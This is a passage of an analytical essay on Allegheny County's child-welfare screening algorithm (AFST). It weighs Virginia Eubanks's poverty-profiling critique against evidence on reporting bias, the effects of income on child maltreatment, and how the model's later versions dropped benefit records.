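Eubanks's evidence that decisions to report families can be biased comes from the county's own research on race. People in the community reported African-American families three times as often as White families, and biracial families four times as often. Screeners treated the groups much more evenly. In a 2010 study, their screen-in rate was 65 percent when the children were White and 69 percent when they were African-American or biracial. Nearly all of the difference therefore arose before screening. Some of it may reflect greater need, but Eubanks worried that a tool that reduced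 screeners' discretion would weaken a check on callers' prejudices.

Something similar can happen with poverty. In a letter to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018), the child welfare advocate Richard Wexler pointed out that a family reported because of poverty is often still poor a year later, and somebody may well report it again. The second call would then count as a correct prediction of risk by V1's re-referral model.

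V1 also used calls from the community as predictors. The county explained in its FAQ that earlier reports count, substantiated or not, because they help predict the outcome. State rules eventually remove old reports from the system, but an unfounded one can stay for a year and 120 days. During that time, a malicious call could raise a family's score.

The county replied that the outcomes the tool predicts are largely independent of its child welfare system. Judges decide on placements after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, and re-referrals come from the public. This partly answers the charge that the model predicts the county's own behaviour, though judges rule only on the cases that reach them. It does not answer Eubanks, because a decision made independently of the county can still be a poor measure of harm.

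The developers' check against hospital records is a better answer. Among children whose highest placement score was 20, 3.14 percent had been to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh because of a physical assault, about 17 times the 0.18 percent rate among children whose highest score was 1. For accidental falls, the rates were 5.25 and 3.79 percent, a ratio of 1.4. High scores were therefore much more strongly associated with assault visits than with visits for falls. But about 97 percent of the children with a 20 had no recorded assault visit, and these figures do not separate poor families from better-off ones either.

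Eubanks was right about what V1 predicted, but the hospital data give some support to the county's position on how closely placement follows harm.

### Whether parents avoid help

Parents who ask for help take a risk, because the office that can connect them with services can also take their children away. Eubanks argued that the AFST adds to this risk by recording what parents ask for. In her magazine article, she suggested that fear of a high score could keep parents away from public services, and that the resulting stress could lead to abuse or neglect.

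Eubanks's most striking example is Stephen's mother, who went to a therapist for help and was reported by that therapist. Private therapists in Pennsylvania also have a duty to report, so a richer mother could have been reported too. Unlike private treatment, though, treatment that the county pays for leaves a record in the county's files.

The county again answers that using services need not raise a score. That may not reassure a parent who is deciding whether to apply for food benefits and cannot know how applying would affect the family's score. People avoid services because of what they believe about the tool, and few parents could work out the real effect even if they could see the tool's weights.

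Eubanks's claim is a plausible prediction about how parents behave, but she supported it with interviews and reasoning, not figures. A fall in benefit applications among Allegheny County parents after August 2016 would have been good evidence for it, especially if neighbouring counties had seen no similar fall. Neither side produced such data in 2018, so the claim remained untested. Giving up benefits would also have been an unreliable way to keep a V1 score down, because past SNAP use would stay on record and, if the county's 45 percent figure is right, many families would have scored higher without benefits.

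### Scores that confirm themselves

Eubanks also thought that a high score could help bring about the outcome it predicts. In *Automating Inequality*, she describes how a high score leads to an investigation, where behaviour that nobody would otherwise have noticed seems to confirm the score. Neighbours who see a caseworker at the door become more likely to call the hotline themselves. The agency asks more of the parent, and a judge is stricter. The parent may then lose the children, which is the outcome the score predicted.

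The county pointed out that investigators and courts never see the score, so judges cannot be stricter in response to it. But the other steps in the chain do not depend on anyone seeing the score. An investigation, whatever led to it, gives caseworkers a chance to find problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The older data show no clear sign that investigations prompt further calls. Before the AFST, 45 percent of the children whom staff screened in had another referral within two years, compared with 53 percent of those they screened out. But this is weak evidence against Eubanks, since some investigated families received services or lost their children to foster care, and either could have prevented another call.

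The tool could not have distorted V1's weights in this way, because all the outcomes used to set them came before the launch. In January 2017 the developers tried rebuilding the model with slightly newer data, found no improvement and kept the old weights.

An individual family could still get caught in a feedback loop, because V1 counted recent referrals. If a high score led to an investigation, and a neighbour noticed it and called the hotline, the new referral could raise the family's next score. The loop could distort the model's weights only when the developers trained a later version on data from after the launch.

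### How much the score decides

Eubanks wrote that if a family's score is high enough, the system "automatically triggers an investigation". The county called this false because a supervisor can override the alert. She answered that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

This dispute is mostly about the word "mandatory", and the county's language is inconsistent. On its website, the county says that allegations "must be investigated" when a score reaches the mandatory threshold. In its FAQ, it puts "mandatory" in quotation marks and insists that the tool does not dictate decisions.

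The figures support the county, since supervisors clearly did not treat the alert as an order. In the first full year, they screened in 63 percent of referrals with a mandatory score and 30 percent of those with a low score. Before the tool, staff had investigated 75 percent of the referrals that would have triggered the alert, though this comparison is rough because the periods and policies differ.

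The county had acknowledged that staff screened out about 30 percent of the highest-risk cases. Eubanks concluded that these cases were baseless and that the tool's error rate was unacceptably high, but the overrides do not establish either claim. A supervisor might close a referral because the allegation is minor, even if the family's record suggests a high risk of placement over the next two years. Because the supervisor assesses the current allegation while the model scores the family's history, a disagreement between them does not show that either is wrong.

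Eubanks also worried that screeners trusted the model more than themselves, because some had asked for permission to change their own risk ratings after seeing the score. A survey of call screeners in February 2017 found more mixed opinions. Half were confident that the AFST could assess risk, and 39 percent always or almost always used it in making their recommendations. Nearly three-quarters said they occasionally came across a score that seemed inaccurate. The survey may have missed some of the tool's influence, since people can be influenced by a number without realising it.

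### Poverty profiling and the poorhouse

Eubanks called all this "poverty profiling". She modelled the phrase on racial profiling and used it to mean singling people out for extra scrutiny because they are poor, regardless of what they have done. She wrote that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), which campaigns against needless removals of children, adopted the term. NCCPR (2019) called it apt and noted that the law professor Dorothy Roberts, a member of its board, had extended the analysis to race.

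The label fits V1 in one important respect. The county took race out of the model but left benefit receipt in, so a fact that applies only to people with low incomes could directly change a score. The label otherwise overstates what the tool did. V1 let records of poverty count for or against a family only after someone had called the hotline about that family. It did not search the benefit rolls for families to investigate, and it did not score all poor families alike, as the 5 and the 14 show.

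Eubanks calls the modern systems a "digital poorhouse". Poorhouses were where American counties housed people who could not support themselves, often under conditions harsh enough to discourage others from asking for help. She thinks the modern systems also deter people from seeking help, monitor those who do, and punish those who break the rules.

Eubanks traces the link in Scientific American through the "scientific charity" movement of the late 19th century. One of its leaders, Josephine Shaw Lowell, argued in 1884 that giving relief without first investigating a person's morals encouraged idleness. The movement's investigators questioned neighbours, shopkeepers and clergy to separate the deserving poor from the undeserving, and built up large files on poor families. They believed their methods were objective, but they refused aid to newly freed African-Americans. Eubanks warns that designers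 can again hide political choices by making them look neutral.

This history helps to explain why governments know so much more about poor families than about others, but the comparison with the poorhouse is less exact as a description of the AFST. Indiana's automated benefits system, which the book also covers, coincided with a million denials of benefits in three years, 54 percent more than in the previous three. The AFST is not used to decide who receives food, cash or health cover. It resembles the poorhouse in that families who accept public help also accept being watched, and that was already true of the county's data warehouse before anyone built a model on it.

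### What the state may do with what it knows

Like the tool's ethical reviewers, the county judged the tool against earlier practice. Its analysis of past decisions found that staff screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. (The methodology report gives 24 percent for its low-risk group, so the 48 percent probably uses a different definition.) If a model can reduce both kinds of mistake, poor families also benefit, because they face most of the needless investigations.

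Eubanks would object to the tool even if it were more accurate, because she opposes making families trade one basic right for another, such as their privacy for food or shelter. She wants governments to collect data without that kind of pressure. She would rather they fully fund public programmes and guarantee decent pay than improve how they sort families in need. The county says it holds the records lawfully and may use them to protect children. Measurement cannot settle whether a government that helps to feed a family may use that fact when deciding whether to investigate the family.

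But the effect on child safety of conceding this point to Eubanks can be measured. The county could stop using benefit records and protect children just as well if those records add nothing to what its other records show about danger to a child. Otherwise, dropping them would mean missing some children who are at risk.

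## What receiving public assistance says about risk to a child

Children in families on benefits might enter foster care more often for several reasons. Their parents might harm them more often than other parents. The families are also more likely to lack food or decent housing, which neglect laws can treat as harm in itself. Officials may also see more of what happens in their homes. Only a real difference in harm clearly justifies giving these families a higher score.

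### Counting harm that agencies never hear about

Official reports cannot show how much harm goes unreported. The US government's National Incidence Studies partly address this by asking professionals about the children they meet, whether or not anyone has told a child welfare agency. The most recent, *Fourth National Incidence Study of Child Abuse and Neglect (NIS–4)* (Sedlak, Mettenburg and colleagues, 2010), recruited 10,791 professionals in 122 counties from schools, hospitals, police departments, public housing agencies and similar places. They filled in a form about each maltreated child they came across during three months in 2005 or 2006. The researchers added a sample of cases that child welfare agencies had investigated, removed duplicates and applied the same definitions to every case. Their stricter definition generally counts only children who suffered demonstrable harm.

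The study classed a family as having low socioeconomic status if its income was below $15,000 a year, if neither parent had finished high school, or if anyone in the household took part in a poverty programme such as TANF, food stamps or subsidised school meals. The table shows how many children per 1,000 were harmed.

| | Low-status families | Other families | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All maltreatment | 22.5 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
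| Neglect | 16.1 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| Abuse | 7.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Serious harm | 9.9 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

These ratios are less reliable than they look because the researchers had no information about family income, education or benefits for 48 percent of the harmed children, and the rates leave those children out. As a worst case, Sedlak and colleagues assumed that all of these children came from better-off families. The differences in overall maltreatment, neglect and serious harm were still statistically significant, but those in physical and sexual abuse were not. On the study's population figures, this assumption raises the overall maltreatment rate in better-off families from 4.4 to about 15 per 1,000. The ratio then falls from 5.1 to 1.5 for all maltreatment, to 1.9 for neglect and to about 1 for abuse.

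The worst case is surely too extreme, since some of those children must have been poor. But a school knows that a family is poor if it gives the child subsidised meals, and it has no similar way of knowing that a family is better-off. The missing cases may therefore include disproportionately many better-off families, and the true ratio could be well below five.

The study also depends on what professionals notice, and some of them, such as public housing staff, deal mainly with poor families. This is less of a problem because school staff identified 52 percent of the harmed children. People's own accounts of maltreatment also give the study some support. They differ by income in much the same way as official records do, according to the research review *Poverty and Child Neglect* (Jones Harden and Berger, 2025).

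Poor children therefore seem to suffer more harm on average, especially neglect. It is harder to say how much of this difference a benefit record captures. The national study combined benefits with income and education, so it cannot show whether children in a poor family on food stamps are at greater risk than children in an equally poor family that never applied.

### When hardship counts as neglect

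Neglect is mostly a failure to provide food, clothing, shelter, supervision, schooling or medical care. Each state writes its own definition, and Jones Harden and Berger note that many of these definitions apply whether or not the parent intended harm. A parent who leaves a young child alone during a night shift because they cannot pay for childcare may meet the definition, just as a parent who leaves the child alone to go out drinking does.

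Some states have a "poverty clause", which excludes cases where poverty alone explains what the child lacks. The clause is hard to apply because a caller or caseworker has to judge whether lack of money is the only cause. If a family has no heating, the parents may be unable to pay the bill, may have spent the money on something else, or both. The AFST scores some General Protective Services reports that present the same difficulty.

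But most neglect cases involve more than a lack of food. *What Does Child Protective Services Investigate as Neglect?* (2022) examined a representative sample of 295 neglect investigations in California. Inadequate supervision was the most common type, at 44 percent, followed by failure to protect a child from someone or something else, at 29 percent. Physical neglect, meaning inadequate food, housing or hygiene, accounted for 14 percent. Investigators noted parental substance use in 41 percent of cases and domestic violence in 21 percent.

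These figures are evidence against the idea that agencies mostly investigate families for being poor. But poverty's role could be larger than the 14 percent figure suggests, because money also buys childcare, and savings make it easier for a mother to leave a violent partner. The figures cover only what investigators recorded, so they don't show what would have happened if the same families had had more money.

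### Who gets noticed and who gets reported

Agencies miss most maltreatment. In the national study, they had investigated harm to only 32 percent of the harmed children, and the rate varied widely with who had noticed the harm. It was 91 percent for children identified by social services staff and 68 percent for those identified by public housing staff, but 20 percent or less for those identified at school. Sedlak and colleagues could not tell whether school staff had failed to report the other children or agencies had screened the reports out. Based on the agencies' screening rules, they found that agencies would probably have investigated 72 percent of the uninvestigated cases if someone had reported them.

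Harm that comes to light through a service for poor families is therefore much more likely to become an official case. Severity may explain part of the difference, because schools see a lot of educational neglect, which agencies may treat as less urgent. Still, a proxy outcome would record harm unevenly under these conditions.

The best-known research on the other side concerns "surveillance bias", the idea that families who use services get reported more because professionals are watching them. Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim (2017), in *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment*, followed 825,763 children for three years after their first report. In the 35 states with suitable records, they compared children who had received services after that report with children who had not. If being watched led to many extra reports, a much larger share of the new reports about children receiving services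 should have come only from mental health or social service workers. The difference was small, at 9.0 percent for children who received services and 7.4 percent for those who did not. Drake and colleagues estimated that the extra attention could have raised the number of new reports about children receiving services by 4.5 percent after three months and 1.8 percent after three years.

Drake and colleagues describe an earlier study by Chaffin and Bard of 2,618 people in family support programmes. Including reports made only by programme staff raised the share of families with a new report from 26 to 27 percent. Widom and colleagues, by contrast, found that adults whom courts had recognised as maltreated in childhood were more likely than similar adults to be reported over their own children, but interviews with those children showed no matching difference in maltreatment. Widom's team suspected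 that agencies had been monitoring these families. Drake and colleagues doubt this because a child welfare agency does not send reports to itself.

The large study is good evidence that contact with social workers and therapists produces few extra reports. But every child in it had already been reported once, and it compared families with and without services, not poor families with better-off ones. It therefore doesn't show whether a teacher or police officer is more likely to make a first report about a poor child than about a better-off one.

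Claiming benefits may not in itself bring much extra scrutiny either. Jones Harden and Berger point out that SNAP and TANF no longer require home inspections and mostly do not require in-person assessments. A family could receive food benefits for years without meeting anyone likely to report them. Public clinics and home-visiting programmes involve much more contact with people who must report suspected abuse.

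Researchers test whether reporters judge poor families more harshly by giving people short case descriptions, called vignettes, that are identical except for details such as the family's income. According to Jones Harden and Berger, such studies have found income bias in what people identify as abuse or neglect. They add that good evidence is lacking on how far this carries over to real reports, because large studies rarely have enough detail to match families on everything except income. *Protocolized abuse screening to decrease provider bias and increase capture* (Chan, Feller and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that tried to reduce bias by introducing a fixed protocol in 2019, so that staff would judge possible abuse by how an injury happened and what the examination found.

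Jonson-Reid, Drake and Kohl (2009), in *Is the overrepresentation of the poor in child welfare caseloads*, looked at what happened to children after a report. They reasoned that if people report poor families merely for being poor, the reported children should resemble other poor children and fare better than reported children from better-off families. The researchers linked child welfare files to records from hospitals, juvenile courts, special education and other services. Poor children with a report had more risk factors and worse outcomes than either comparison group, including more hospital stays because of violence. The researchers concluded that greater risk, not class bias, explained most of the overrepresentation of poor children.

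This comparison is especially relevant to the AFST, which scores only families that someone has already called about. Poverty seems to go with worse outcomes among those families too, but that does not rule out bias in reporting. For example, people might report a poor family once they think the risk to a child is 10 percent, but wait until 20 percent before reporting a better-off one. If half the reported poor families have a risk of 10 percent and half have a risk of 50 percent, their average risk is 30 percent. If every reported better-off family has a risk of 20 percent, the poor families still have the higher average risk, even though callers held them to a stricter standard.

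Poor families' greater need probably accounts for more of the difference in reports than surveillance by service providers does. It is much less settled whether people treat the same facts differently when a family is poor.

### How unequal recording misleads a model

Even a moderate difference in how often officials record harm can lead a model to learn a difference in risk that does not exist. Suppose 10 percent of children suffer harm whether or not their families are on benefits, but officials record 60 percent of the harm in families on benefits and 30 percent in other families. The model would learn a risk of 6 percent for children in families on benefits and 3 percent for other children.

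A more realistic version lets the true rates differ as well, at 12 percent for children on benefits and 8 percent for the others.

| | On benefits | Not on benefits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Harmed | 120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Share of harm recorded | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Harmed according to the files | 72 | 24 | 3 |

The model now learns risks of 7.2 and 2.4 percent. If *h* is the true rate of harm and *r* is the share of harm that officials record, the ratio in the files is

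(h₁ / h₀) × (r₁ / r₀) = 1.5 × 2 = 3.

Receiving benefits helps predict harm, because children on benefits are at greater risk than other children. But the model estimates that they are three times as likely to suffer harm, when the true figure is one and a half times.

The calculation assumes that officials never record harm where there is none. If they also mistake hardship for neglect in 2 percent of the 880 safe families on benefits, they add about 18 false cases. The files then list roughly 90 children on benefits as harmed instead of 72, and the ratio rises to about 3.7.

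Because the AFST ranks families against one another, this kind of error can put them in the wrong order. For example, a family not on benefits might have some other problem that doubles its true risk from 8 to 16 percent. With only 30 percent of harm in such families recorded, the model puts its risk at 4.8 percent. An ordinary family on benefits has a true risk of 12 percent, but the model puts it at 7.2 percent and ranks it higher. The family on benefits then gets too much attention, and the family whose child is in greater danger gets too little.

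How serious this is depends on the recording rates, and 60 and 30 percent are invented. If the real rates were 33 and 30 percent, a true ratio of 1.5 would look like 1.65, which might be tolerable. The county cannot work out the real rates from its own files, because they don't include unrecorded harm.

### What happens when families get more money

Poor children suffer more harm, but a lack of money may not be the cause. Depression or addiction, for example, could reduce a parent's income and also endanger a child. To isolate the effect of money, researchers look for cases in which families' incomes changed for reasons unrelated to the families themselves.

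Jones Harden and Berger know of only one randomised experiment of this kind that isolates income. Wisconsin randomly assigned families on TANF to receive either all the child support paid for their children or only part of it, with the state keeping the rest. Families who received the full amount got $101 to $180 more a year and were about 10 percent less likely to face an investigation over the next two years. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the policy mattered, but the effect is surprisingly large for so little money. The other main studies in the review used policy changes or chance differences in timing.

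| Change in income | Result |
|---|---|
| $1,000 more a year for single mothers through US state tax credits | 8 to 10% lower chance of an investigation |
| $1,000 more in tax benefits during a child's first year, California | 3% lower chance of an investigation and 8% fewer days in foster care by age 3 |
| $1,000 more from Alaska's yearly payment to residents | 10% lower chance of an investigation by age 3 |
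| A benefit cut that reduced family income by 30%, Denmark | 25% higher chance of a child entering foster care |

The California comparison relies on tax rules that depend on when a child is born. Two families whose babies are born weeks apart, on either side of the end of a tax year, can receive quite different amounts in the first year. Parents of babies born in December usually pose no more or less risk than parents of babies born in January, so a later difference in investigations is likely due to the money.

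Most of these results concern investigations, which could fall because children are safer or because families look less poor to callers. In the tax-credit study, the extra $1,000 reduced the chance of neglectful behaviour by mothers, as measured in survey data, by 3 to 4 percent, less than half the fall in investigations. It had no effect on abusive behaviour. Money may therefore change both how parents behave and how often others report them. In Alaska, higher payments were also associated with fewer deaths by age five among children whose families had already been referred, which is much harder to explain by a change in reporting.

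Studies of particular policies mostly link more support for poor families to fewer neglect reports. Raissian and Bullinger (2017), in *Money matters*, found that a $1 increase in the minimum wage led to 9.6 percent fewer neglect reports, with the drop concentrated among children under 13. Brown, Garrison and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Rates of Child Maltreatment in States With Medicaid Expansion*, compared states that opened Medicaid to more adults from 2014 with states that did not. Expansion was associated with 422 fewer neglect reports a year per 100,000 children under six, compared with a starting rate of 3,944 in the states that did not expand, but with no clear change in physical abuse. However, neglect rates showed no significant association with the share of parents who had Medicaid, which weakens the case that health cover was the cause.

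In *Association Between State Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Policies, Child Protective Services Involvement*, Johnson-Motoyama, Ginther and colleagues (2022) counted how many of four options each state had adopted to make food benefits (SNAP) more generous or easier to keep. Between 2004 and 2016, each additional option was associated with 353 fewer investigated reports per 100,000 children, about 8 percent of the 2010 average, and with fewer children in foster care. But the number of SNAP recipients rose by only 4 to 5 percent. Even if a third of all children were on SNAP, this rise would add fewer than 2 percent of all children to the programme, which does not easily explain an 8 percent fall in reports. Steadier benefits for existing recipients may have helped, or the states may have made other changes that the researchers could not measure.

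The newest study examines Rx Kids, a programme that in January 2024 began offering every expectant mother in Flint, Michigan, $1,500 during pregnancy and $500 a month for the baby's first year. Nearly all of them took it up. *Cash Transfers in the Perinatal Period and Investigations of Infant Maltreatment* (Agarwal, Shaefer and colleagues, 2026) compared Flint with 21 similar cities, weighted so that their earlier trends matched Flint's. The share of infants with a maltreatment investigation in their first six months fell from 21.7 to 15.5 percent in Flint and rose slightly in the other cities. After weighting, the programme's estimated effect was a fall of 7 percentage points, or about a third.

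That estimate is imprecise, with a range of 1 to 13 points. Substantiated cases also fell, but the drop could easily be due to chance. Flint is also a single city that chose to run the programme, so something else may have changed there in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues looked for other major changes in local services, the economy or investigation practices and found none.

*Association of Expanded Child Tax Credit Payments With Child Abuse and Neglect* (Bullinger and Boy, 2023) examines emergency hospital visits related to abuse or neglect after the monthly child tax credit payments of 2021. Visits fell in the four days after each payment, but the decline did not last.

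Together, the studies provide good evidence that extra income reduces families' involvement with child welfare agencies, and reasonable evidence that it reduces neglect. The evidence that it reduces abuse is weaker, and the size of the effect varies too much between studies for any single figure to be reliable.

### Why a helpful benefit can look like a danger sign

Families who receive benefits have more reports, even though benefits may make children safer. *Investigating the Poverty-Reducing Effects of SNAP on Non-nutritional Family Outcomes*, a review of the field, found that most studies associated SNAP with less maltreatment. Yet one study found a higher risk of abuse and neglect in counties where more people received SNAP. The likely explanation is selection, meaning that families apply for food benefits because they are in difficulty, and the difficulty raises the risk.

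An invented town shows how this works. It has 1,000 children in poor families and 4,000 in better-off ones. Among the poor families, 800 children are on benefits and 10 percent of them suffer harm. The other 200 have parents who never applied, and 12 percent of them suffer harm. In the better-off families the rate is 4 percent. Benefits therefore lower the risk for poor children by 2 percentage points. But a model that sees only who receives benefits compares the 800 with everyone else, whose average risk is

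(200 × 12% + 4,000 × 4%) / 4,200 = 4.4%.

Children on benefits appear to be more than twice as likely to suffer harm. This prediction is correct, even if officials record every case, but it misleads when the county uses it to compare a poor family that claimed benefits with one that did not. The 200 children whose families never applied are in the most danger, but the model gives them the same low score as better-off children.

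The model's scores also move in the wrong direction when families start or stop claiming benefits. If the town persuades the remaining 200 families to claim, about four fewer children will suffer harm, but 200 more will get a high score. If fear of the score leads 100 families to give up their benefits, about two more children will suffer harm, but the scores of all 100 will fall.

Better information about need would fix much of this. If the model included each family's income, it would compare poor families with other poor families, and receiving benefits would lower the score. V1 had no data on household income and used rough substitutes, such as the poverty rate in the family's ZIP code. The county's statement that benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families suggests that those substitutes, or the details of the benefit histories, partly accounted for need. Where benefits raised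 a family's score, the increase may have reflected need that the benefits were already helping to meet.

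## 2018 to 2020: the county drops benefit records

In December 2018 the county replaced V1 with V2, which no longer uses families' histories of cash and food benefits. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in its V2 methodology report, published in April 2019, that the benefit data had changed over time and no longer matched the data behind V1. Eubanks had spent 2018 criticising those predictors, but the county's reason for removing them was technical rather than a new belief that they were unfair.

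This kind of mismatch can make a model less accurate. If the software learned a weight for months on food benefits, and the county's systems later store something slightly different in that field, the weight may no longer fit the data. The developers dropped most of the mental health and drug treatment fields for a similar reason. Diagnostic categories had changed, and nobody could translate the old ones into the new. They planned to restructure those fields and bring them back. The report mentions no such plan for benefit records, and it does not discuss whether those records had raised poor families' scores.

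### What replaced them

| | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes predicted | Placement and re-referral | Placement |
| SNAP, TANF and SSI histories | Yes | No |
| Birth records | No | Yes |
| Type of allegation | No | Yes |
| Mental health and drug treatment | Detailed histories | Whether a person has any record |
| Neighbourhood poverty rate | Yes | Yes |
| Variables used | 112 | 126 |

V1 did not include the caller's allegation, although screeners had always relied on it heavily. The developers thought this omission might have made the scores less believable to staff. V2 has 14 variables for the current allegation, with categories such as truancy, neglect, a caregiver's substance abuse and an inadequate home. It still uses only the category, so two neglect allegations are entered the same way even if one is much more alarming.

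The developers dropped the re-referral model for several reasons. A high score could mean only that a child was in the middle of a custody dispute and relatives were calling repeatedly about the same thing. Screeners did not find that high re-referral scores identified cases that needed investigating. Racial differences are largest at the referral stage, so a model trained to predict new referrals tended to over-represent Black children. When the team compared scores with hospital records, the re-referral score added nothing to the placement score. In giving these reasons, the developers largely conceded Eubanks's objection that re-referral measures what the community chooses to report. Her parallel objection to placement still applied to V2.

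V2 still includes some information about public assistance. One of the new birth-record variables is whether Medicaid paid for the child's delivery, and another is whether private insurance did. V2 also has two variables for the mother's education and four for the poverty rate where the family lives. The Medicaid variable is a single yes or no, compared with 30 benefit variables in V1, but it has no time limit. V1's measures of time on benefits went back three years at most, while in V2 a 15-year-old's score can still depend on who paid for the delivery.

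### How the new model chooses its variables

V1's developers had selected variables with cut-offs that they admitted were rather arbitrary. For V2 they used a method called LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which selects the variables and sets their weights in one step. The software looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + ...),

where λ is a penalty on the size of the weights. A variable stays in the model only if it reduces the error by more than its weight adds to the penalty. In the simplest case, where the predictors are on the same scale and unrelated to one another, LASSO moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.2, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.6, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0, which removes the variable.

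To choose the penalty λ, the developers divided the training records into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They used the λ that gave the best AUC, which left 126 of the 451 candidate variables in the model.

The team fitted the model on 32,224 records of children whom staff had screened in for investigation between April 2010 and July 2014, and tested it on another 13,577. V2's AUC was 0.76. Two more complicated methods, which combine hundreds of decision trees, did no better, and an ordinary logistic regression scored 0.64. The developers preferred LASSO to the tree methods because it produces a plain list of weights, which is easier to install and check for errors.

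The AUC of between 0.77 and 0.78 in the original V1 report was too high for a fair comparison with V2's 0.76. The developers had put each child in either the training data or the test data, but they had not kept siblings together. Siblings share their parents' records, and agencies often remove them at the same time, so the team tested V1 on some families whose outcomes were already in its training data. For V2, the developers put all the children on a referral in the same set. The AUC of 0.70 that the county gave for V1 elsewhere is a fairer comparison, though the samples differ.

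V2 was slightly less accurate for Black children, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.77 for other children. Non-Black children also still received scores that were too high for their actual rate of placement, a milder form of the fault that Chouldechova and colleagues had found in their copy of V1. The developers were reassured that being flagged as high risk was associated with a similar relative increase in placement for both groups. Flagged Black children were 3.1 times as likely to be placed as unflagged Black children, and the ratio for other children was 3.2. However, similar ratios do not prove that flagged children in both groups are equally likely to be placed. If 60 percent of flagged children and 20 percent of unflagged children were placed in one group, and 30 and 10 percent in the other, both ratios would be 3.

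The report does not break down V2's accuracy by income or benefit receipt, so it cannot show whether removing the benefit histories changed anything for poor families.

### Default decisions at both ends of the scale

With V2 the county also replaced V1's "mandatory" alert with two protocols. Under the high-risk protocol, the county investigated a referral unless a supervisor overrode the default and explained why in writing. Under the low-risk protocol, the recommendation was to close a referral without an investigation, and the county later made this the default. Where either protocol applied, the screener saw the protocol's name instead of a score. The rules had changed by April 2024, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described them again.

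| | V2 in 2019 | By April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | Score of 18 to 20, with a child aged 16 or younger | Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 |
| Low-risk protocol | Score of 1 to 10, with every child 12 or older | Score of 1 to 12, with every child 7 or older |

In 2019 the high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of referrals and the low-risk protocol 4 percent. The county's first rules thus pushed six times as many referrals towards an investigation as away from one, although the county had argued that a model would spare families needless investigations as well as find children in danger. A family with a ten-year-old could not qualify for the low-risk protocol even with a score of 1. The later rule makes it much easier for such families to qualify.

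Out of every 1,000 referrals in the test data that staff had investigated, V2 would have flagged about 238 as high-risk. The county placed at least one child within two years in 113 of these and none in the other 125. It also placed children in 98 referrals that V2 would not have flagged. These numbers are based on the report's table of results, which gives a placement rate of 47.6 percent for flagged referrals, while the report's text gives 43 percent. Neither rate is comparable to the 22.3 percent for V1's mandatory group, because the V2 figures leave out referrals that staff had screened out and count a flag as correct if any one of the children was placed.

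### What is known about V3

The county has said much less about the third version (V3). A note under a chart in its 2024 summary of research refers to V3 scores for July 2019 to December 2020. V3 may already have been in use then, or analysts may have calculated the scores afterwards. The summary does not list V3's data sources. The county's online collection of documents about the tool describes only V1 and V2, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' main page about the tool says only that the scores come from the county's data warehouse.

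The most specific description of the current version's sources is in a blog post from April 2023, Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare*, which lists child welfare, court, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. V2 did not use court records, so the list seems to describe something newer, but the post also gives the low-risk rule from 2019 and may mix up two versions. Benefit histories are not on the list, so the county had probably not restored them by 2023, though only a published list of V3's variables could confirm that.

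### When other variables carry the same information

The invented families from earlier can show how redundant encoding works after the county removes a variable. Half of the families are poor. All the children have the same 10 percent risk of harm, but the files show rates of 6 percent for poor families and 3 percent for the others.

Now suppose that 40 percent of poor families and 10 percent of the others have a record of public mental health treatment. Within each group, families with this record are no more dangerous than families without it. As long as the model knows who receives benefits, the treatment record adds nothing and gets a weight of zero. When the county removes the benefit variable, the record becomes useful, because it helps to reveal which families are poor. The model's prediction for families with the record is

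(0.4 × 6% + 0.1 × 3%) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 5.4%,

and for families without it,

(0.6 × 6% + 0.9 × 3%) / (0.6 + 0.9) = 4.2%.

| Family | Prediction with the benefit variable | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, with a treatment record | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Poor, no treatment record | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Better-off, with a treatment record | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Better-off, no treatment record | 3.0% | 4.2% |

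The average prediction is now 4.68 percent for poor families and 4.32 percent for the others. The gap has shrunk from 3 points to 0.36, which is an improvement for poor families as a group. But families with a treatment record score higher, whether or not they are poor, even though the record does not help predict harm. Removing the benefit variable has shifted part of the error onto people who went to a public clinic.

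V2 contains similar variables. Three of them record whether the child, a parent or the alleged perpetrator has no behavioural health history, which may only mean that the person paid for treatment privately. This history comes from the county's data warehouse. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Data Warehouse* (2018), the county built the warehouse by combining records of publicly funded services and added other sources later.

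How much of the gap remains depends on how well the other variables identify poor families. Suppose the model contains a variable for births paid for by Medicaid instead of the treatment record, and that 90 percent of poor families and 5 percent of others have had such a birth. The same calculation predicts about 5.8 percent for families with a Medicaid birth and 3.3 percent for those without one. The average gap is then about 2.2 points, so removing the benefit variable narrows it much less than it did with the treatment record.

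V2 has a Medicaid variable of this kind, along with neighbourhood poverty and more than a hundred other predictors. Together they very likely carry some information about who is poor. One could measure how much by retraining the model with and without the suspect variables, as the American Civil Liberties Union later did in its own tests, and comparing the scores of poor and better-off families. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* describes a similar test with race, in which two LASSO models of out-of-home placement, one with race and one without, selected largely the same other predictors. This is consistent with leaving race out changing little, but it does not show whether the weights, and therefore the scores, stayed the same.

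Removing every trace of poverty from the model would not necessarily improve its predictions. In the example, every family would get the same prediction, which is correct because their true risks are equal. But if poor children suffer more harm, as the national evidence suggests, a model with no information about poverty would underestimate their risk. The model exaggerates poor families' risk because harm is recorded unevenly, and deleting predictors does not change how harm is recorded. To correct the exaggeration, the county would need a better measure of harm than placement, or at least a way to check placement against one.

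### Checking the scores against hospital records

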